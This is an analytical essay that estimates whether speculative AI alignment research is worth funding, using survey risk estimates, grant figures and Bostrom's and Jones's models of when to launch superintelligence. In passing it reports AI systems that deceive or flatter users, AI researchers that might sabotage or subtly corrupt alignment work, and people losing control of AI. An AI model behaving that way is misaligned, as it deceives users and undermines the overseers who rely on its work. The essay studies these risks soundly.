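That is about $36 million, at the exchange rate implied by the $7.5 million figure for OpenAI's share in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). To meet the charity threshold, the fund must cut the risk by about 1 in 1.1 million, less than twice the cut that the British government threshold requires. The two thresholds are close because Britain counts so few people and values each of them at much less than an American agency would. A British official and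 a philanthropist should therefore disagree about far fewer projects than their American counterparts.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is about twice as large. ARIA's *Funded projects* (2026) still gives its budget as £59 million and lists an open rolling call for cybersecurity work. If catastrophe prevention were the only benefit, the programme would have to cut the risk for people in Britain by about 1 in 900,000 to pay off. With the same three factors, that requires a 1.1% chance of success. The charity threshold requires a cut of about 1 in 520,000 and a 1.9% chance of success.

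The programme's recent history shows how U can fall while research continues. ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate that developers could offer powerful AI through a restricted interface with quantitative safety guarantees, instead of through a general-purpose chatbot. That plan would be most useful if the most dangerous systems were not openly available. ARIA says rapid progress at the frontier disproved this assumption, and gives that as one reason for dropping a planned second phase of demonstrations in physical systems. Even if the programme's mathematicians had proved every theorem on schedule, its original route to preventing a catastrophe would still have become less promising.

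ARIA does try to address the other half of U by requiring its programmes to aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". This is a sensible rule for selecting projects, but an agency's belief that nobody else would do the work is not an estimate of how likely that is. ARIA now lists some of the theory projects, including one on the learning-theoretic agenda, as closed, which may mean only that their contracts ended.

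Since the change of plan, catastrophe prevention is also a smaller part of what the £59 million buys. Tools for proving that critical software works correctly would be valuable even if advanced AI never threatened anyone, whereas a pure theory of agents has no comparable second use. If those ordinary benefits were worth half the budget, the cut in risk would have to justify only the other £29.5 million, and the required chance of success would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6%.

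### Larger grants

The $10 million in the running example is a realistic sum. Coefficient Giving recently approved that amount to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant it has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution.

Resolution nearly fits the definition of a long shot. Its founders describe their plan as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and write that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. With the usual values of R, S and U, the $160 million grant passes the American government threshold if the portfolio has at least a 1-in-320 chance of success, and the charity threshold if it has at least about a 1-in-26 chance.

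Those values may not suit Resolution well. Its founders hope that any success would make people more confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be aligned. That confidence reduces risk only if developers act on it, perhaps by choosing a safer training method. Resolution also plans to publicise any evidence it finds that alignment is very difficult. If such a warning led developers to slow down, the research could prevent a catastrophe even if all its technical bets had failed. A funder who takes this possibility seriously should count a convincing negative result as a second kind of success, with its own values for S and U.

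A grant can also take people away from other useful work. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting experienced researchers whom other new organisations need. If a $10 million project takes five people away from work that would have cut the risk by 1 in 100 million, it has to cut the risk by that much more to be worth funding. For a project close to the government threshold, this would raise the required cut by about half.

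Money may be becoming less scarce than researchers. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), Resolution anticipates a possible influx of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. If another donor would have paid for the same project, a funder's contribution is only whatever that donor does with the money instead. She can then make little difference even by funding an excellent project, and estimates of P don't account for this.

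The table gives both thresholds for projects of different sizes, with R at 1% and S and U at 10% each. The government threshold is the American one, even for the British programmes, and counts only Americans alive today. The charity threshold counts all 8.2 billion people and assumes it costs $5,000 to save a life. Larger projects need a higher chance of success, but they should also be more likely to succeed, so the table alone doesn't give a reason to prefer small grants. A $10 billion project, however, would miss the charity threshold even if it were certain to succeed, because it would cut the risk by only 1 in 10,000. It would need to cut the risk by 1 in 4,100 to save as many people as GiveWell's charities could with the same money.

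| Project cost | Government threshold: cut in risk | Government threshold: chance of success | Charity threshold: cut in risk | Charity threshold: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 517 million | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 4,100 |
| $10 million | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 410 |
| $36 million (Alignment Project) | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 110 |
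| $79 million (Safeguarded AI) | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650 | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 52 |
| $160 million (Resolution) | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 320 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 26 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 517,000 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 41,000 | 24% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 52,000 | 19% | 1 in 4,100 | More than 100% |

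## Is there evidence that speculative research reaches those odds?

The risk from AI is probably large enough to make good speculative research worth its cost to people alive today. Survey and forecast estimates of that risk differ by a factor of thirty or more, but a team with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success could pass the government threshold even if the risk is near the low end. There is far less evidence about whether speculative research works. No speculative agenda has succeeded yet, and published figures for what $10 million achieves differ more than 100,000-fold, largely because their authors had to assume them.

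### Estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3% on average. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

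A funder who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the average of their answers rather than the median, and the average gives full weight to very worried respondents.

An earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a lower estimate, near 3% for extinction this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several much higher estimates from people at AI companies, including one from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment.

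| Who | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, average 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI this century | Near 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no deadline | About 50% |
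| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) |

The individual answers show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is. Irving gave his answer in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

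In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the result is weak evidence about the chance that 5 billion people die. Almost all the panellists also already worked on AI risk, and 269 of them had at least two years' experience in it.

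We have to adjust each of these numbers before using it as R, the risk that misaligned AI causes a global catastrophe. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive. If half of the median 10% involves mass death, and the danger is spread evenly over a century, R is about 0.5% per decade. The tournament's figure becomes 0.3% to 0.4% per decade, and Hubinger's is above 10%.

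Suppose, as before, that a success would remove 10% of the risk (S), and that there is a 10% chance that it would be used and that nobody else would have found it in time (U). With R at 0.3%, the team that wants $10 million needs a 1-in-1,600 chance of success to pass the government threshold and a 1-in-120 chance to pass the charity threshold. With R at 10%, it needs 1 in 52,000 and 1 in 4,100.

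### Can anyone rely on these numbers?

Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited replied. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the average is too high. But even if everyone who didn't answer the question thought the risk was zero, the average across all those invited would be about 1.4%, so the low response rate alone can't account for all of the concern.

The wording of questions is a more serious problem. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions differ somewhat, but it is hard to see why the answers should be 56 years apart.

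Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous edition of the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked four differently worded questions about extinction and similar outcomes, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. So the answers about risk are more stable than those about dates. This makes it less likely that the wording confused respondents, though people can consistently give the same wrong answer.

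The surveyed researchers may also be repeating one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and warned that their answers probably echo published polls of experts. Researchers read those polls too, so a thousand similar answers may reflect far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

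Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", citing a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. That survey asked a different question from AI Impacts, and the results need not conflict, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about other things.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and the philosopher David Thorstad has made similar criticisms. We can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past cases, and the chance of an asteroid impact by using a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. An AI catastrophe has no past cases and no tested theory. We might trust an election forecaster whose past predictions came true about as often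 as she said they would, but a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 10% chance.

Forecasters' record on AI isn't reassuring. Shulman and Thornley mention an August 2021 exercise in which forecasters predicted results on four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, the results on two of them were outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a better record by asking for precise predictions and measuring their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column. That will show who understands AI progress, but it can't directly test a forecast of extinction.

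The main reply to the sceptics is that a funder has to decide anyway, and that refusing the grant assumes the benefit is too small to justify it. People also seem able to judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing its exact size. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

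Shulman and Thornley add that a risk estimate doesn't have to be accurate if it only has to exceed a low value. This argument works well for the government threshold. With S and U at 10%, a team with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success passes if R is above 0.19%, and every adjusted estimate in the table is higher than that. The argument works badly for the charity threshold, where the same team needs R to be above 2.4%. The median researcher and Hubinger would disagree about funding that team, and no evidence now available would settle who was right.

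### What past failures tell us

The published record contains little evidence about long shots. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify things. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on designing agents that accept correction. The review ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the speculative work appears. It therefore shows that researchers know how to make progress on the faults of existing systems, but not whether they can make progress on a theory of future ones.

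Past failures also provide little evidence about whether speculative research reaches those odds. By one guess mentioned earlier, ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. If twenty people tried independently and each had a 10% chance of success, there was only a 12% chance that all would fail, so the record is fairly strong evidence against odds that good. But if each had a 1-in-410 chance, which the charity threshold requires of a $10 million project, all twenty would fail 95% of the time. It would take about 1,200 independent failures to rule out odds of 1 in 410 with the confidence that scientists usually want.

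A supporter can't argue that her agenda has a 1-in-410 chance of working just because there is no good record to cite against it. She has to give a reason why this particular approach might work, such as a partial result that would be surprising if the approach were wrong.

### What $10 million is assumed to buy

Most analyses assume how much risk a given sum removes, without separately estimating the chance of success. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 40 million for each $10 million. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so the first $10 million would cut risk by about 1 in 840 million. With the most favourable risk and effectiveness values in his main simulations, where the starting risk is at most 2%, the cut is 1 in 31 million. In the simulations that allow a starting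 risk of up to 10%, the largest cut is about 1 in 6 million.

Greaves and MacAskill start with what they consider a very cautious 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe over the century. They suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million for each $10 million spent.

Gan (2026) builds a more detailed model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. One AI company divides its computing power (compute) between serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. Over 18 months, its systems progress from automating programming to outperforming top experts, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of them. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition to that knowledge cuts all later danger by the same proportion. Half of this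 learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so the company must quadruple that compute to double this half of the learning.

If the company raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to about 15%, taking the extra compute from customers, the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it does more of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51%, because knowledge gained earlier helps protect against more of the danger still to come.

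These results depend heavily on how well safety research works. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan stresses that the results follow from those judgments and are not estimates. In a version of the model where safety research is a quarter as productive, nearly the same increase in safety compute lowers the risk from 98% to 97%.

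Gan doesn't price the compute, but we can roughly estimate its cost from Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If that spending kept doubling every six months, the extra safety compute would cost about $11 billion over the 18 months, and each $10 million would cut the risk by 1 in 6,300. If the risk started at 1% and fell in the same proportion, each $10 million would cut it by about 1 in 475,000.

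The table compares these figures with the cuts a $10 million project must achieve, which are 1 in 52 million to meet the government threshold and 1 in 4.1 million to meet the charity threshold. It also includes Chevalier's estimate for asteroid defence and Cotra's for research on responding to new pathogens.

| Assumption | Cut in risk per $10 million | Government threshold | Charity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
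| Jones, baseline | 1 in 840 million | Fails | Fails |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 1 in 40 million | Passes | Fails |
| Jones, most favourable values, risk up to 2% | 1 in 31 million | Passes | Fails |
| Chevalier, asteroids | 1 in 25 million | Passes | Fails |
| Cotra, pathogens | 1 in 20 million | Passes | Fails |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1 in 10 million | Passes | Fails |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 1 in 8 million | Passes | Fails |
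| Jones, most favourable values, risk up to 10% | 1 in 6 million | Passes | Fails |
| Gan, 75% starting risk | 1 in 6,300 | Passes | Passes |

The asteroid figure has the firmest basis, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Nobody has measured the effect of AI safety spending on the chance of catastrophe. The figures clustered in the middle of the table cover different dangers, and several are deliberately cautious, so their similarity shouldn't be taken as agreement.

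The calculation multiplies the effect of spending by the value of a life, so a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. But we know much more about the value of a life. The usual American figure is only about five times the British one, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's figure for what $10 million buys is 84 times the one from Jones's baseline. For judging whether safety research is worth funding, it is therefore much more useful to study what the research would achieve than to refine the value of a statistical life.

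Expert opinion doesn't settle whether speculative research reaches those odds. The 272 panel members thought that cost-effective precautions would lower all 24 risks and leave only five above 10%, but their answer doesn't include the cost of those precautions, and it covers every kind of precaution rather than speculative research alone.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A funder may have no idea whether a theory of agents would cost $10 million or $10 billion. For such cases, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the effort needed as equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Success is then as likely to come while total spending rises from $10 million to $100 million as while it rises from $100 million to $1 billion, although the second increase costs ten times as much.

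If each tenfold increase in total spending has a chance k of producing success, then adding x to a total of z has a chance of

k × log<sub>10</sub>((z + x) ÷ z).

For a small grant, this is nearly proportional to x ÷ z. If k is the same for both, a dollar given to an agenda that has received $10 million does about a hundred times as much as one given to an agenda that has received $1 billion.

Suppose researchers have spent $10 million on the theory without success, and k is 2%. A grant of another $10 million would double the total. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so the grant would have a 0.6% chance of producing the theory, or 1 in 166, which passes both thresholds with the usual values of R, S and U. If researchers had already spent $1 billion, the same grant would have a 1 in 11,600 chance and would fail both.

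The grant's effect also depends on future spending. If other funders will raise the total to $100 million before dangerous systems arrive, whatever this funder does, her grant only raises the final total to $110 million. That increases the chance of having the theory in time by 1 in 1,200. Since this figure already allows for other people finding the theory, U now only has to cover the chance of adoption. If that chance is 30%, the grant easily passes the government threshold and only just passes the charity one. The case for funding an agenda early is therefore weaker than it looks if the agenda is neglected now but will soon be popular.

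The result also depends heavily on the shape of Jones's curve. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If that still holds, but each tenfold increase in spending cuts the risk by the same amount, starting from $1 billion already spent, then the next $10 million cuts the risk by about 1 in 413,000. That is some 2,000 times as much as on his curve, and enough to pass both thresholds instead of neither. The initial risk, the value of life and the effect of the full budget are the same in both cases.

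Cotton-Barratt's assumption is reasonable when we know almost nothing about a problem, but it fails when we know more. If the research needs a $200 million experiment, the first $10 million may achieve nothing. If each proof depends on the last, doubling the money may not make the work much faster. Other funders may also have neglected an agenda because they looked closely and found that it couldn't work. A funder who thinks so should lower their guess for k.

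### How much people already spend

The whole field spent less than $100 million in 2020. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than ten times that in 2026.

AI companies may spend similar amounts. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. At least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of that year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, and safety took 6% of it, safety compute would have cost around $240 million in the second quarter. This estimate is rough, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the 6% is based on staff's best efforts to label one week's work. The estimate also excludes salaries.

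A total for the whole industry is hard to produce. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't account for each kind of work separately. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead uses a language model to classify companies' publications by title. But some companies' lists contain formal papers and others' contain blog posts, so the shares aren't directly comparable, and a count of titles doesn't measure what the work cost.

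On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, a tenfold rise in total spending makes the next dollar worth about a tenth as much. This makes estimates from 2020 look too generous for alignment research as a whole. The same reduction may not apply to speculative research such as a theory of agents, since most of the new money could have gone to work on current models. The relevant total for that theory is spending on it and its close substitutes, which could still be tiny.

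### Will the result arrive in time?

Suppose the team needs ten years and finishes in 2036. Going by the AI Impacts respondents' date of 2042, the theory would more likely than not arrive before machines outperform people at everything, though dangerous systems could come earlier. Other forecasters think 2036 would be much too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 AI Futures Project update whose title predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning that AI systems would rapidly improve their successors.

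Researchers don't even agree on whether AI can already improve itself with little human help. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about a quarter thought it could, a fifth expected this within two years, and a third thought it would take between three and 25 years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems do a growing share of the company's development work but can't yet design their own successors unaided.

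If the funder gives the theory an even chance of arriving in time, it needs twice the chance of success to be worth funding. If she expects the dangerous period to begin in 2027, a ten-year project is worth funding only for partial results, or in case she is wrong about the date. Short timelines raise R for the coming decade, which favours more safety spending, but they also favour research that could be useful within a year or two.

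Developers also have to use the result, and they have shown some willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep up, and in 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems. But the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring and audits and, as Gan points out, doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety research. None of this comes close to testing whether a company would replace its whole way of building AI because of a theory. Companies are much more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training.

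### Will AI systems do the research anyway?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested AI systems that do alignment research. The researchers asked the systems to devise training methods that would reduce each of ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users, without making the model much less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

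They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the AI systems off with the humans' ideas didn't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who had to propose a method in one attempt. Still, a funder should now be wary of paying people to do this kind of work if its results won't be needed for several years. If AI would produce the same result in time with 80% probability, the funder should credit the human project with only a fifth of the benefit.

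All ten problems had public benchmarks, so the AI systems could check whether an idea had worked, but there is no such benchmark for a theory of agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that AI systems could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if the AI doing the research wasn't trying to sabotage it.

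That possibility strengthens the case for some speculative research. If developers hand alignment research over to AI systems, they will need ways to check it, and a theory of what a correct solution looks like could be very valuable if it existed before the handover. The case for funding many further theorems is weaker, because AI is already good at mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. A funder might therefore pay people to choose the right definitions now and leave many of the proofs for later.

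### Claims that nobody can check yet

Some claims about long shots can't be tested until it is too late to use the answer. We can't observe whether a theory of agents would let us control a superintelligent system until such a system exists. If no catastrophe happens, we may never know whether the research prevented one. Because the odds at issue are as low as 1 in 410 or 1 in 5,200, even if a long series of projects failed, every one of them could still have been worth its cost.

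A funder can check smaller claims along the way, such as whether the theory predicts something surprising about current models, whether engineers at an AI company would use an early version, and whether an AI system given the same problem produces the same result for a few thousand dollars. She could give the team $1 million for two years and make the other $9 million depend on what she finds. If the first stage can show that the approach is hopeless, she risks much less than $10 million on an idea that will probably fail.

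## What changes if people alive today could live much longer?

The estimates so far assume that anyone saved from an AI catastrophe lives out an ordinary lifetime. But superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most diseases and stop ageing if it were safe. Alignment research would then protect much longer lives, which strengthens the case for research that can keep pace with AI development. However, about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could save them, research that requires development to wait for decades might lead to more deaths than it prevents.

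### Now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish longtermism, and his earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to potentially fatal surgery for a disease that will certainly kill the patient if left untreated.

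In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

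If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, each person has a nine-in-ten chance of dying at once and a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 more years. That averages 140 years, more than three times what she would have had otherwise.

Bostrom doesn't recommend taking this gamble. The model leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer, and it gives a person's thousandth year of life the same value as their next year.

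### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r is how fast the risk falls. If the risk is below this level, waiting does more harm than good. The table applies the formula to several cases.

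| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work is slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high. When it is fast, the wait is soon over.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The next table shows one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

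| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting matters most to the now-or-never choice. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. People are more eager to reach life after the launch if it will be better. For the last row, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics that imply a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

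The best waiting time also differs between people. Under the basic formula, someone with five years left should want an immediate launch even at a 50% risk, while someone with 70 years left would wait 14 years. Bostrom infers that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually shorten the wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left.

Bostrom considers one view that would favor a longer wait before launching superintelligence. If dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond 70 adds little, the young deserve more weight, and a risky launch threatens them most. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their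 next year in exchange for excellent health.

These models overstate how many people will die in the near term. If 2.5% of people died each year, 205 million would die in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate of about 0.76%, the best wait in the first row rises from 9 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls to 6%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

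Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years.

### Richer lives and longer lives

Before Charles Jones modeled safety spending using the value of an ordinary remaining lifetime, he studied how much risk longer lives would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, he considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first use it, and calculates the highest risk worth taking.

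The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones represents this rate with γ, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| What AI provides | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited consumption justifies little risk of catastrophe, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more of it. (If γ is close to 1, extra consumption keeps more of its value, and 10% growth alone justifies a 35% risk.) Halving the death rate makes a much larger difference. In Jones's model, this raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones describes the extra years as "in the same units" as the years people would lose in a catastrophe.

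Most of the effect comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and starts with a death rate of 1%, so the value of a remaining life is proportional to 1 ÷ (1% + 1%). When the death rate falls to 0.5%, this becomes 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%), a third more. That gain would justify up to a 25% risk of death. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the effect.

Jones's cut-offs also apply when only people alive today count, provided those people discount their own futures at 1%. Jones counts people born later too, but births affect his formula only by lowering the discount rate.

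Jones and Bostrom agree that longer lives can justify much greater risks than wealth can. Jones assumes a halved death rate to see what would follow, and Bostrom assumes the death rate of a 20-year-old, but neither gives evidence that AI would extend life that much.

### What this means for long shots

Consider again the funder who might give $10 million to a team working on a mathematical theory of AI behaviour. If the work can proceed alongside AI development, longer lives make it more valuable, because everyone it saves has more to lose. On the cautious figures used earlier, the team needed a 1-in-5,200 chance of success to pass the government threshold. How far that falls depends on how the funder values the extra years:

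- If all 1,400 years count equally, a saved life is worth 35 times as much, and the team needs a chance of only 1 in 180,000.
- If she discounts the years at 3%, a saved life is worth 1.8 times as much, and the team needs 1 in 9,300.
- If all years count equally but she gives life extension only a 10% chance, a saved life is worth 4.4 times as much on average, and the team needs 1 in 23,000.

In the last case, most of the value comes from an unlikely but very large benefit, the pattern that raises worries about fanaticism.

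The charity threshold hardly changes. A child whom a bednet saves from malaria this year would be alive to benefit from superintelligence, so saving her becomes more valuable too. A philanthropist who could buy bednets should still want the team to have about a 1 in 410 chance of success. Longer lives therefore strengthen the case for alignment research compared with ordinary consumption, but not compared with other ways of saving lives.

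#### When safer AI arrives sooner

Research might also lead people to launch earlier instead of reducing the risk they take. In Bostrom's basic model, anyone who is waiting launches when the risk falls to a certain level, regardless of where it started. Suppose the risk is 50% and falling by 10% a year when a breakthrough halves it. The best wait drops from 9.4 years to 2.8, but the risk at launch is 19% either way.

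The breakthrough is still extremely valuable because it shortens the wait before launch by 6.6 years, during which about 400 million people would die at the current death rate. Since the benefit comes from the shorter wait, a funder would be mistaken to count it as a 25-point cut in the risk of extinction. If competition forced companies to launch immediately whatever the risk, the breakthrough would cut the risk by 25 points.

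Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. This complicates U, the chance that developers use a result that nobody else would have found in time, because developers might use the theory but give up the added safety by launching earlier.

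#### Research for a short pause

A theory could be especially useful during a short pause after the first superintelligent system exists. Bostrom models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly while making it safer. The tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help, because developers can launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad.

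A theory that made such tests more precise could save lives in both cases. But it would have to be ready before the pause, since a pause of a few months is too short to start a mathematical research programme. This favours funding some theory early, particularly theory that researchers could quickly apply to a real system.

#### Research that needs decades of delay

Now suppose that the theory would take 30 years and remove the entire risk, but only if nobody built superintelligence in the meantime. At the current rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.9 billion people would die during the wait, or 23% of the 8.2 billion alive today. (Some of the dead would be people born after the wait began, but today's population will also die faster as it ages, so the figure is a reasonable rough guide.)

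If the risk of launching now is 10%, an immediate launch gives 7.4 billion people much longer lives in expectation. Waiting gives them to 6.3 billion, over a billion fewer, even though the theory works perfectly. If the risk is 50%, launching now gives long lives to only 4.1 billion people, so waiting is much better. The two options are equal at a risk of about 23%.

Without life extension, the same wait would cause no extra deaths, since superintelligence wouldn't have saved the people who died during it. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would then seem an excellent reason to wait. So whether a slow research agenda is good for people alive today can depend on what one expects safe superintelligence to do for medicine.

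The comparison is much worse for a theory with little chance of success, because the deaths during the wait are certain. With a 50% risk and a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, waiting 30 years for the theory alone would save about 3 million long lives in expectation and lose more than 900 million. Such a theory can't justify a long delay by itself. But if governments are going to pause anyway, the funder doesn't have to count the deaths against her project.

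On this view, even a very short delay could cancel a project's benefit. The $10 million project that just meets the charity threshold saves 2,000 people in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in 17 minutes, so delaying safe superintelligence by that long would cancel the benefit. A small research team is unlikely to delay superintelligence, but a theory that developers could use only after years of redesigning their systems might delay it.

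Houlden's (2024) forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which extends Jones's work, examines delay without counting longer lives. In most of his cases, a six-month pause that cut AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% made people worse off because they had to wait for faster growth. Delay can therefore leave people worse off even if superintelligence does nothing for medicine, though these results depend on his assumption that AI would produce 30% growth.

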